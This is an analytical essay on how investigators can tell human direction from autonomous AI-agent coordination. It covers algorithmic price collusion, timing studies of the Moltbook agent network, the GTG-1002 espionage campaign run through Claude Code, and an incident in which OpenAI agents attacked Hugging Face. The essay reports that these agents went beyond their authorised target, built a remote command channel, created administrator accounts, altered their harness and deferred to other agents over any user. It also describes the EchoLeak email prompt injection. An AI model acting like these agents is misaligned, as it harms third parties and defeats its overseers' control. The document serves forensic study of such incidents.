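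Riedl found broadly similar results with three other models, while a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to break out of the swings. All the experiments used the same game. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues for wider use of such tests, with the guessing game as an example. That is good advice for anyone claiming that a group is more than the sum of its parts, but none of these measures can identify a cause outside the data.

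### Disturbing one system and watching the others

A better method is a disturbance test, in which an experimenter changes what one system does and sees whether the others respond. The methods above estimate *P*(*B* | *A* = *a*), how B behaves when A happens to do *a*, while a disturbance test estimates *P*(*B* | do(*A* = *a*)), how B behaves when the experimenter makes A do *a*. If the experimenter picks the moment of the change at random, a hidden scheduler can't have caused both A's action and B's response.

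Economists have used this test on pricing algorithms. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each program adjusted its prices by trial and error to earn more, and could see past prices but not send messages. After many thousands of rounds the programs were charging well above the competitive price. Calvano and co-authors measured the result as

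Δ = (*π* − *π*_N)/(*π*_M − *π*_N)

where *π* is the average profit, *π*_N the profit under ordinary competition and *π*_M the profit if the firms acted as a single monopoly. Zero means full competition and one means perfect collusion. In their main experiments Δ was typically between 0.7 and 0.9.

High prices alone did not prove coordination, because both programs used the same learning method and might both have failed to learn how to compete. Calvano and co-authors therefore took a pair that had settled on high prices and forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices climbed back towards their old level. Two programs that had separately got stuck on a high price would not have reacted like this. The price cuts worked as a punishment that made undercutting unprofitable in most cases.

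A rival's price cut may be a punishment, but an ordinary competitor may also lower its price to keep its customers. The case for collusion therefore rests on the whole sequence, including the high starting price and the return to it. It would also help to force one program's price up and see how the rival responds. A rival that cuts its price after any surprise, in either direction, may be reacting to an unfamiliar situation rather than punishing a price cut.

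In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models in a similar market. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions considerably affected how high prices went. Here too, two copies of a model might both favour high prices without responding to each other. Fish and co-authors therefore also examined how the agents would behave in situations that had not arisen in the original runs, and found that the agents kept prices high partly to avoid starting a price war. This is evidence that they took their rivals' likely reactions into account.

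Both studies show that high prices, and even punishment for undercutting, can arise without an agreement between the firms' managers, but neither establishes whether people have agreed on anything. Two managers could secretly agree to punish undercutting and program their software to do it, and a forced price cut would provoke the same response. If they instead agreed on a fixed price and entered it by hand, the cut would provoke no response. The test can distinguish interaction from parallel behaviour, but investigators need the prompts, the code and the managers' correspondence to find out whether the interaction was instructed.

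After an incident it is often too late to disturb the systems deliberately, and disturbing a live attack could make it worse, but investigators can look for disturbances that happened anyway. Wijk and colleagues describe a team of agents that had stored a modified program in a shared cache, with one agent, B, responsible for it. The program vanished and B did not respond. Another agent, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only one agent should write to the cache. It looked up how long a teammate had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, received no veto and uploaded its copy. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over and held off making its own changes. Parallel behaviour would not explain why D waited for B, or why B then deferred to D.

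The mass stop on July 12 is a much less useful disturbance because many ordinary agents disappeared along with the coordinators. Activity on the board would have fallen even if no agents had been following the coordinators.

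## What timing can show when instructions were not recorded

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Within days, agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion and announcing the end of humanity. Outsiders could see who posted and when, but not the instructions each agent's owner had given it. Researchers who wanted to know whether people had prompted the posts therefore had to rely on indirect signs, and the most ambitious attempt used timing.

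### Who could post

Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how such agents used Moltbook. The owner installed an instruction file that told the agent to check the site at set intervals, a routine called the heartbeat. At each check, the agent downloaded a list of steps from Moltbook and followed it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The owner could also tell the agent at any time to post something. In both cases, Moltbook received the same kind of request from the same account.

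Some posts on Moltbook may not have involved an agent. *Agents in the Wild*, by Zhang, Mei and colleagues, reports that the official rule allowed people to act only through an AI assistant. But *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that a person could solve the site's entry test by hand and then post through the agents' interface. The security firm Wiz also found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone. It contained the keys to about 1.5 million agent accounts, which belonged to roughly 17,000 human accounts, and anybody with a key could post as that agent.

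Ownership records don't help much. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that a person verifies a new agent by email and a post on X, but *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) says the link to a human operator is optional. Nearly all of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents had exactly one agent, and Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that there were no bot farms. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Wiz's figures, and one person could run many agents through separate X accounts.

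Even when an agent posts about its owner, the post may not show who prompted it. In one post that Willison quoted at the time, an agent wrote that "my human gave me hands" and described scrolling through TikTok on its owner's phone. The owner presumably connected the phone, but a reader can't tell whether he also asked for the post. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which draws on 61 days of data, acknowledges that it cannot determine whether any given agent was autonomous, human-directed or human-operated.

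### Measuring regularity

Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* starts from the heartbeat. Moltbook's instructions at first told agents to wait at least four hours between checks. A scheduled agent should therefore post at fairly even intervals, and an owner who steps in to request a post should disturb the pattern. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean:

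*CV* = *σ*/*μ*

Gaps of 3, 4 and 5 hours have a mean of 4 hours and a coefficient of 0.2. Gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours have the same mean, but a coefficient of about 1.1. (The calculations in this section divide by the number of gaps when finding the standard deviation. Dividing by one fewer, as many programs do, gives slightly higher values.)

Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts up to February 10. Only 9,838 accounts, or 17.6%, had the five posts needed for classification.

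| Coefficient | Li's category | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1 to 2 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%) and those above 1 as human-influenced (54.8%), and left the rest unclassified. Li acknowledges that there was no set of posts of known origin to check these thresholds against.

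### Punctual agents with irregular posts

Moltbook went offline after Wiz's discovery, for 44 hours by Li's count. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours except during the outage, so that its record has ten gaps of 4 hours and one of 44. The mean gap is 84/11 ≈ 7.6 hours and the standard deviation is about 11.5 hours, so the coefficient of variation is about 1.5. This agent would count as human-influenced although nobody prompted any of its posts. To bring its coefficient below 1, the agent would need 77 four-hour gaps, which is nearly 13 days of regular posting besides the outage, and the whole study covered only fourteen days.

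In the methods section, Li describes one filter, which removes gaps of less than a second, and mentions no step that removes gaps spanning the outage. If those gaps were left in, they could have caused many scheduled agents to be classed as human-influenced. Consistent with this, the autonomous share was 47.9% for February 3–6 and 39.3% for February 7–10, the two periods after the restart that Li analysed separately, compared with 15.3% for the full study. But short periods also leave less time for other irregularities, and many new accounts had joined, so the outage may explain only part of the difference. Li has published the analysis code, so somebody could rerun it without the gaps spanning the outage.

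The heartbeat also schedules only the checks, and the agent decides at each one whether to post. If it posts with probability *q* at each check, independently of what it did before, the coefficient is √(1 − *q*). An agent that checks the site punctually but posts at half of its checks has a coefficient of 0.71, which puts it in the mixed group. To stay below 0.5, it would have to post at more than three in four checks.

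Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found that the interval between checks dropped from four hours to 30 minutes on February 5, in the middle of Li's study. An agent that posted at every check for two days on each schedule would have 12 gaps of four hours and 96 gaps of 30 minutes, which gives a coefficient of variation of 1.24.

Agents can also respond to events, such as an incoming email or a mention by another account. If the events arrive at random, at a constant average rate, the gaps between them follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The coefficient of variation is then close to 1, which is Li's threshold for human influence. Bursts of events push it higher. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *MoltNet* that agents, especially popular ones, tended to post more after their most upvoted post,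 which would make their timing uneven without any prompt from the owner.

Posts that people instructed can also be mistaken for autonomous ones, because people can use schedulers. Li acknowledges this but thinks that keeping to a schedule would take an operator too much effort. That seems doubtful, since software can time the posts. A post that an owner ordered in advance for the next check would also be on schedule.

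| Invented case | Did a person prompt the posts? | Coefficient | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent posts every four hours | No | 0 | Autonomous |
| Agent checks every four hours and posts half the time | No | 0.71 | Unclear |
| Agent responds to events that arrive at random | No | About 1 | Borderline |
| Agent switches from four hours to 30 minutes | No | 1.24 | Human-influenced |
| Agent posts every four hours, with one 44-hour outage | No | 1.5 | Human-influenced |
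| Person schedules handwritten posts every four hours | Yes | 0 | Autonomous |

When the schedule is known, it makes more sense to examine individual posts than to reduce the whole record to one number. The investigator can mark when checks were expected, allowing for outages and schedule changes, and list the posts that fall between checks. Once replies to mentions and other events are excluded, the remaining posts may have been prompted by a human. In the outage example, the list would be empty if the investigator restarted the four-hour count when the agent came back.

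### What an early return proves

Li relies mainly on the outage to validate the method. Moltbook had cancelled every agent's login token by the time it restarted on February 3, so an owner had to log the agent in again before it could post. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of accounts overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents came back first and that the coefficient therefore measures human involvement.

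Every agent that returned after the restart needed a person to log it in, including those that then ran entirely on schedule. An early return therefore shows that somebody noticed the restart quickly. Attentive owners may also prompt their agents more often, so an early return is weak evidence that a person chose what the agent posted.

The comparison may also be circular. The outage leaves a long gap in the record of any account that posted both before it and in the first six hours after it, and that gap raises the account's coefficient. The general population includes accounts that stopped posting before the outage and accounts that joined later, neither of which has this gap. So we should expect more irregular accounts among the early returners even if no owner had prompted an account to return. The size of this effect depends on how many of the early accounts had posted before the outage,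 which Li does not report.

The 36.9% baseline comes from Li's earlier version, dated February 7, which classified 7,807 accounts with at least three posts. The February 12 version requires at least five posts and covers five more days. Its overall figure is 54.8%, but it repeats the 87.7%, the 36.9% and the accompanying test statistic unchanged. Li attributes the higher overall figure to the longer period and to leaving comments out of the calculation. The higher minimum probably contributed too. Three posts have only two gaps between them, and the coefficient of variation of two gaps cannot exceed 1 (or 1.4 using the sample standard deviation), so few or none of the accounts with three posts could have counted as irregular.

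Replacing 36.9% with 54.8% would shrink the difference from about 51 percentage points to 33, but it would compare early returners classified by the old rules with a population classified by the new ones. Both figures need to be recalculated on the same accounts, without the gap the outage created.

Li also gives two incompatible accounts of which agents returned first. In one passage, the human-influenced agents did. In another, agents on a heartbeat "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed posting before human operators did, which Li offers as an explanation for the 47.9%. If Moltbook cancelled every token, the second account can't be right as it stands. If the method would have passed the test whichever group returned first, the test provides little support for it.

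Even the length of the outage is uncertain. The start and end times Li gives, 17:35 UTC on January 31 and 13:25 on February 3, are about 68 hours apart. The figure of 44 hours fits if the outage began on February 1, which Li gives elsewhere as the date. Both versions include February 2, yet Li counts 101 comments from four accounts on that day, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity around February 1–2, so the site may have been partly working. Anyone using an outage as a natural experiment should first establish when it began, when it ended and who could still post.

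### When the other signals disagree

Li also checked whether timing matched two other possible signs of human involvement. One was content, such as promotional language or phrases suggesting that the agent was completing an assigned task. The other was ownership, such as whether the X account behind an agent had any followers. In the later version, timing was not significantly associated with content (*P* = 0.20) or ownership (*P* = 0.42), and both associations were very weak (Cramér's V of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1).

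Li interprets this as evidence that timing and content are independent. An owner might prompt a thoughtful post at an odd hour, and a scheduled agent might post advertisements all day, so the two measures could capture different kinds of human influence. The content measure was also crude, because it relied on matching keywords and phrases. The less favourable reading is that timing doesn't measure human influence very well, so we shouldn't expect it to match other signs of that influence.

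The earlier version makes the favourable reading harder to accept. In it, both signals agreed with timing. The share of agents whose owners had no followers rose from 18.3% among the most regular accounts to 28.5% among the least regular, and Li argued that this relationship should not appear if the coefficient captured only random variation. In the version five days later, the relationship was gone, and Li treated its absence as informative too.

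Missing data may explain some of the reversal. Both versions have 18,651 owner accounts, although the number of agents more than doubled, so ownership information may be missing for many of the newer agents. The null result therefore doesn't refute the method, but it removes the main support the earlier version had and leaves the method dependent on the outage. Li worked under severe time pressure, with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

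### Six viral themes

For each of six themes that had attracted attention, Li searched for the first post, classified the account that posted it, and compared how common the theme was before the outage and after the restart.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in the theme's share after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5 times | Probably human |
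| Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion | Irregular | 2.9 times | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5 times | Probably human |
| Hostility to humanity | Mixed (0.88) | 7.2 times | Probably human |
| Talk of "my human" | Unclassified | 3.9 times | Suggested by Moltbook |
| Secret languages | Unclassified | 1.6 times | Mixed |

Li stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account. But only four of the six first accounts could be classified, and autonomous accounts were rare. If four classified accounts were drawn at random, there would be about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none were autonomous and about a 39% chance that at least three were irregular. The origins are therefore roughly what one would expect if an account's timing were unrelated to whether it started a theme. The coefficient also describes an account's habits over two weeks, and an owner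 who prompts most posts may not have prompted the first one on consciousness.

The falls after the restart are some evidence of a human origin, but they could have other causes. Tens of thousands of new accounts joined in the later period, and if they wrote about other things, each theme's share would fall even if the original agents posted as before. Li attributes the fall in "my human" to a disruption of Moltbook's suggested topics, which included something the agent had helped its human with. Li's verdict on hostility to humanity rests only on that theme's fall. The earlier version called the theme mixed, before Li added a rule that a fall by more than a factor of two indicates a human origin.

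Parallel behaviour caused by a shared model is a good rival explanation for the posts about consciousness. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that the writer Scott Alexander connected his own agent and got posts much like the others. He also pointed out that Claude, the model behind many of the agents, tends to drift into talk about consciousness when it converses with copies of itself. Li considers the first consciousness post too sophisticated for an agent to have produced unless a human carefully composed it, but this argument is weak because current language models write such posts easily.

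Tracing particular items gave better evidence of human involvement than the coefficient did. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. People were probably behind a good part of what made headlines.

### The four busiest commenters

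Timing is more convincing in the case of four accounts that together wrote 131,399 comments. On the 877 posts where at least two of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and about three quarters of the gaps were under a minute. Nearly all of their dated comments appeared on February 5. Li concludes that one person controlled all four.

Some shared cause seems very likely, and the finding doesn't depend on the outage or the heartbeat. The cause could be a single operator running one script, or several people using the same commenting software on the same feed. The wording of the comments doesn't favour a single operator, since comments by different accounts in the group were about as similar as comments by the same account. Li suggests there were either several operators or one who deliberately varied the prompts. Somebody presumably set up the software for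 mass commenting, so the goal would be a human one carried out automatically, whoever chose the words.

The four accounts' share of the traffic is less certain. Li puts it at 32% of all comments up to February 5, out of a total of 405,707. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.2 million comments from a period only two days longer, and Zerhoudi and colleagues report a peak of 2.2 million in a single day between February 4 and 6. If the four accounts wrote only the comments Li found, they wrote about 6% of those in *The Moltbook Files*.

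### Later studies of Moltbook

Li describes the 226,938 posts as the complete public record up to February 10, but later collections make that very doubtful. Brach and colleagues list another research group's collection with 760,000 posts by February 9. Feng and colleagues counted 356,389 posts on February 9 alone that carried the signature of one token-trading scheme, more than Li has for the entire fortnight. Each missing post merges two gaps between posts into one longer gap. If posts are missing at random, the effect is the same as when an agent skips checks, so a perfectly regular account that lost half its posts would have a coefficient of 0.71.

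The most direct evidence against Li's interpretation comes from the busiest accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active accounts still running in early March had irregular timing, which they define as a coefficient of at least 0.7. Yet these accounts were plainly automated, since they typically acted every few minutes or faster, and the busiest made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These accounts are not typical, and Zerhoudi and colleagues counted both posts and comments, while Li counted only posts. Even so, the results show that timing can be irregular without a person prompting each action.

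Zerhoudi and colleagues also pooled 545,833 gaps between actions from all 100 accounts, tested whether the actions came at random, and firmly rejected the idea. But the pooled gaps would fail such a test even if each account acted at random at its own average rate, because a mixture of exponential distributions is not itself exponential. Ruling out random timing would require testing each account separately.

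Time of day is another clue. According to Brach and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours and inferred that people often triggered the posts. That is a reasonable inference about the platform as a whole, but an agent on a laptop may stop when its owner closes the lid, and an agent that posts about its work will have more to post about while its owner is giving it work. The daily pattern shows that the agents depended on people's schedules, which could happen without anyone asking for a post.

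Timing can be more informative when investigators know exactly when an instruction changed. Zerhoudi and colleagues dated six changes to Moltbook's files and compared behaviour before and after each. On February 14, for example, the site told agents not to post cryptocurrency promotion in its largest community, and the daily number of such posts there fell by 83%. But the daily number of all posts there fell by about 80%, so most of the decline probably had some other cause. Promotion's share of posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. To isolate the effect of an instruction, investigators need a comparison group of agents that did not receive it.

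### Agents that run continuously

Li accepts that platforms without a four-hour cycle may need different methods, but still expects autonomous activity on them to follow predictable patterns that human intervention disturbs. This is unlikely to hold for agents like those in the Hugging Face attack, which have no waking schedule. Such an agent starts each step when the last one ends, so the gaps between its actions mostly reflect how long the model takes to respond and each tool call takes to run.

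Suppose an agent takes 95 steps with gaps of 5 seconds and 5 steps with gaps of 8 minutes because it is downloading large files. The coefficient of variation of the gaps is 3.6, well within Li's "very irregular" range, although nobody has intervened. A person who typed a new order between two of the short steps might barely change the coefficient.

Software design also affects the timing of an agent's requests. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared this timing across several web-browsing agents. Claude's requests were fast and consistent, Gemini's were slow but consistent, and those from ChatGPT and AutoGen, a framework for building agents, varied much more. The differences seemed to depend more on how each system was built than on the type of agent. To use timing as evidence, an investigator would need a baseline from the same model and harness on a similar task, with no person involved.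 Even then, a departure from the baseline could come from a slow server, a container reset or a message from another agent.

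## Testing for a human operator or a planted instruction

Investigators with access to transcripts, logs and consoles can look for the instruction itself, rather than relying on timing as outsiders must. The backward search starts from the harmful action. It also helps to list every route through which a person could have directed the run and check each one.

### Seven checks

The checks follow a run from the text it started with to the data it sent out.

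| Check | What a positive result means | What an empty result means |
|---|---|---|
| Original task and system instructions | A person set this goal, though the wording may cover only part of the action | Nobody ordered the action in writing at the start, but someone may have done so later |
| Messages added during the run | Somebody was steering, if a person wrote them | Nobody steered through this channel, if the transcript is complete |
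| Approvals | A person knew of the step and allowed it | The agent needed no permission, or got it from another agent |
| Operator logins | Somebody or something used the operator's account at the time | Nobody used the ordinary way in, but orders may date from before the run |
| Changes to the harness | Somebody or something altered what the agent could do or what it was told | The agent worked under the same conditions throughout |
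| Outside documents read | A command in one of them may be a planted instruction | No planted instruction in the material on record |
| Outgoing connections | An outside party could receive data or send commands | No remote control over the network, unless it went through a permitted service |

Agents can log in as administrators and change the harness, the software that carries out their tool calls, so neither proves that a person was involved. Agents created 22 administrator accounts in OpenAI's systems, and some agents altered their harness. The investigator has to find out who or what made each login or change.

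The harness can also influence an agent without instructing it to attack. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the harness and system prompt of its public products. The July agents had neither. People at OpenAI made an attack more likely by choosing those conditions, but that choice was not an instruction to attack.

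Human approvals also need to be distinguished from human direction. On June 27, on-call staff advised that an earlier ExploitGym run could continue. The decision had serious consequences, but no agent had asked for it and nothing suggests that the agents learned of it, so it is not evidence that a person was directing them.

### When an empty result is evidence

Finding nothing in a log is evidence against human direction only if the log would probably have recorded it. Suppose an investigator starts out 20% sure that somebody was steering a run. If the console log would catch steering nine times out of ten, and never shows steering that did not happen, an empty log lowers the probability to about 2%:

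0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024

If the log would catch steering only three times out of ten, the probability falls only to about 15%. (All these figures are invented.)

One way to test whether a log is complete is to check it for human actions known to have happened. People at OpenAI launched large ExploitGym experiments from July 7, so a complete record of operator activity should include those launches. It should probably also show what stopped so many agents at once on July 12. If such events are missing, the absence of a human order from the log is only weak evidence that no one gave one.

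Several searches that find nothing may also be no stronger evidence than one if the same company exports the transcripts, the console log and the login records, because a single omission could affect all three. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues could check tasks, messages and documents in the transcripts, but they had to rely on OpenAI for information about logins and consoles.

### GTG-1002: people at the decision points

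In a 2025 espionage campaign, humans directed an AI that did most of the work. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group it calls GTG-1002 used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

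The human operators entered a target, and their software had Claude divide the attack into small technical jobs and pass them to other instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. The operators approved the move from surveying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take, while Claude did the work in between.

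Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. In a shorter summary, Anthropic says people intervened at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign. If each target counts as a campaign, 30 targets would involve 120 to 180 decisions, though most attacks probably didn't get far enough to need them all.

It isn't clear what "effort" measures. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. Measured by time, the human share in these examples is between about 1% and 14%, so the 10–20% figure must include something else or refer to other parts of the campaign.

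The operators had control that these percentages don't measure. They picked the victims and could have stopped an attack at any decision point, so the checks on the original task and on approvals would both be positive. But an investigator with only one sub-agent's transcript could miss the human order further up the chain, because the transcript might contain only a routine technical request from another instance of Claude.

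Several security researchers doubted Anthropic's evidence. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who complained that Anthropic had not given defenders any indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses, that help others recognise an attacker. In heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Kevin Beaumont makes the same complaint and Daniel Card dismisses the report as a marketing stunt. Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's requests for technical information. The day after publication, it corrected its summary, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

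The complaint about indicators is fair, but indicators would mainly help others confirm the intrusions and perhaps the link to China. To check the 80–90% figure, outsiders would need something like a dated list of prompts and approvals for at least one target. Even that list would be incomplete, because Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude. If the operators spent weeks choosing targets, building their software or using other tools, Anthropic's estimate of the human share would be too low.

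*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports a broader objection from some researchers, who had found that agents could not yet perform multi-step tasks without human input. The Hugging Face attack has made this objection out of date and Anthropic's account more plausible, although the behaviour of OpenAI's models in 2026 can't confirm what Claude did in 2025.

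### Hugging Face: orders from other agents

In the Hugging Face case, the original task is evidence against a human order. It allowed agents to use only the specified bug, and at least some of them recognised that the attack went beyond this limit. One reasoned that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another noted that the task did not tell agents to help each other, so the message board was risky. Wijk and colleagues searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for agents' views on whether hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task, and found no agent that had concluded it was.

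The orders and approvals that arrived during the runs came from other agents. Wijk and colleagues think the agents may have taken these requests and assignments as instructions. Some read like decisions by a superior. When one agent was considering an experiment that would probably ruin its own run, another authorised it to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath". A third agent, facing a similar choice, reasoned, "We should obey collective." An agent with access to credentials for a cloud service noted that the board had not prohibited their use outside Hugging Face, and apparently concluded that it was free to try them.

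Another agent recognised a serious security breach and briefly considered notifying someone, but reasoned that there was "No user". It could have been wrong, but its remark is what one would expect if no person had written to it since the original task.

The operators of GTG-1002 could refuse permission at each decision point. On the message board, only other agents could refuse it, and an agent could ignore them.

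### A command channel run by agents

When a compromised machine checks the same outside location for commands at short, regular intervals, investigators have long treated this as a sign that a remote operator is there to write them.

On July 11, one of OpenAI's agents built a channel of this kind. A script on Hugging Face's servers checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds, carried them out and uploaded the results. To Hugging Face, this would have looked like an intruder controlling its servers remotely, which it was, although the intruder was a group of agents.

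Regular polling therefore shows only that a machine will run commands from anyone who can write to the command file. To find out who wrote them, an investigator can compare the commands in the file with the tool calls in the transcripts. If a command matches a tool call, an agent wrote it. If it doesn't, a person may have written it, or the transcript may be missing. Collecting the results doesn't prove control either. That same evening, a separate run read four of the uploaded result files without accessing the compromised servers itself.

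Relays have also become a more ambiguous sign of a human operator. Human attackers often send their traffic through other people's machines to hide where it comes from, but OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the agents used the sandbox they had taken over because it was useful when direct access to Hugging Face was blocked.

OpenAI concludes that organisations should no longer assume that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. Assuming that nobody is directing them would be just as wrong, because a person could use the same sort of channel to send a hundred agents one order a day.

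### Speed, working hours, language and mistakes

A rate of several requests a second rules out a person typing each one, but an ordinary script can be just as fast, and a person can approve a plan and then leave the software to carry it out. Speed alone therefore doesn't show that a model was working autonomously rather than assisting a person interactively, though Anthropic claims that it "proves" this for the GTG-1002 campaign.

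The Hugging Face attack was slower on average, although no person is known to have directed it. Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 actions, an average of one every 22 seconds between the first and the last. Anthropic's figure is a peak, and an action may involve several requests, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, they give no reason to think that faster attacks are more autonomous.

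Pauses may be more informative. If a run repeatedly stops at important decisions and continues only after receiving a message, the investigator can check who sent it. A pause alone doesn't establish that a human was involved, since the agents on the board also waited for one another's approval.

Activity outside working hours does not rule out a human operator either. The busiest hour for joining the Hugging Face attack began at 08:00 UTC on Saturday, July 11, which was one in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Staff there were probably not directing each step at that hour. But an operator who makes only four to six decisions can easily fit them into a working day while the agents continue overnight. It therefore makes sense to examine the times of approvals and new orders separately from those of all other actions. Anthropic published no such times for GTG-1002.

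People can also create a daily pattern without steering anything. Wijk and colleagues found that many more agents joined the message board after OpenAI launched further batches on July 10 and 11. Someone who saw only the activity might have taken these increases for an operator returning to work.

Language is weak evidence because models can write in many styles. On the board, agents used long strings of abbreviations joined by underscores. But when one submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, it described the change as "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge", which a human engineer could easily have written. In a case like GTG-1002, the operators' prompts would be more useful than Claude's output, though people can also have a model write their prompts.

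Some mistakes suggest that a language model carried out the work, but they don't show who set the goal. Claude, for example, reported credentials that failed and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. These mistakes may have increased human involvement, since Anthropic says the attackers had to validate the results carefully.

### Telling a planted instruction from a command or a request

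An agent may receive an instruction from its operator, another agent, or an outsider who planted it in a document. The wording can be identical in all three cases, so the investigator has to establish who wrote the text and how it reached the agent.

| | Operator's command | Another agent's request | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it usually arrives | As a user's message or through the console | In a message or shared file | In an email, web page or other material that the agent reads |
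| Who wrote it | A person with authority over the run | Another agent, during its own run | Somebody without authority over the run |
| Usual relation to the task | Sets or changes it | Often serves the writer's task | Departs from it and benefits the author |
| Best confirmation | Console and login records | The writer's transcript | The document's origin, and similar runs that never received it |

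EchoLeak, the 2025 email exploit against Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a fairly clear example of a planted instruction. Researchers at Aim Labs, whose work Ezell and colleagues cite, carried it out as a demonstration. In a real attack of this kind, an investigator would expect to find that the user had not asked for the disclosure, that an outsider's email contained text meant for the assistant, and that data had gone to someone the user had not chosen.

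To complete the explanation after finding the email, Ezell and colleagues would also look for weaknesses in the system, such as poor input filtering or giving the agent more access than its task required. They also describe instruction hierarchies, under which a model should give some sources, such as the system prompt, priority over others, such as text returned by tools. To see why the hierarchy failed, an investigator would need the input exactly as the model received it, including any labels the harness had attached to the email.

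Another agent's request is harder to distinguish from a planted instruction, because both can arrive in material that the agent reads while working. Both can also lead the agent to deviate from its goal. OpenAI's list of causes for the Hugging Face incident includes messages that had this effect on other agents.

Machine-to-machine coordination differs from human instruction mainly in who wrote the messages, and the names on the message board did not prove who wrote them. In principle, an OpenAI employee or an intruder with access to the package store could have posted orders under an invented name.

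A message written by a person would not match any agent's transcript. Wijk and colleagues sampled 100 messages and could not trace one of them to a transcript. By Wilson's formula, that result is consistent with about 110 to 3,400 untraceable messages on the whole board. Most of these probably came from agents whose transcripts are incomplete or missing, but a few could be human orders.

But an order that hundreds of agents followed should be easy to find from its effects. Wijk and colleagues ranked messages by how strongly other agents reacted to them. An investigator could check whether an agent wrote each of the top-ranked messages. This would be a much better test for a hidden operator than another random sample.

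### Human causes without an instruction

Even if all seven checks find no instruction, people may have caused the behaviour through training. OpenAI believes the agents' habit of using improvised channels came from training with its official collaboration tool. Working together helped when the tool was available, and the models generalised this to situations where it wasn't.

OpenAI reviewed the reasoning of agents in past training to see how the unauthorised communication had developed. Often an agent first left a note in shared storage as memory or to test the system. Other agents found the note, sometimes inferred that they were not alone, and started using the storage to collaborate. During part of the research model's training, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, increased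 sharply. Some of the training took place while the earlier message board was in use, so the model may have learned from that board itself.

Training also rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not inspect. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Nobody had told the agent to copy the program, but people had designed the task and the reward.

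OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but Wijk and colleagues could not test it because the agreed scope of their investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The increase during training also doesn't establish that the collaboration tool caused the behaviour. A better test would be to give a version of the model from before the collaboration training the same impossible tasks and package store, and count how many agents began leaving notes.

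The published figures can't replace that test. The research model produced most of the transcripts with traces of the board, but comparing how likely each model's agents were to join requires knowing how many agents OpenAI launched on each model.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that resulted from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Its account of the events in May makes this combination seem less rare, because the earlier board also began with an agent that could not complete its task, in that case during training. Much of the behaviour that led to the July attack on Hugging Face had therefore appeared before, although the attack itself was new.

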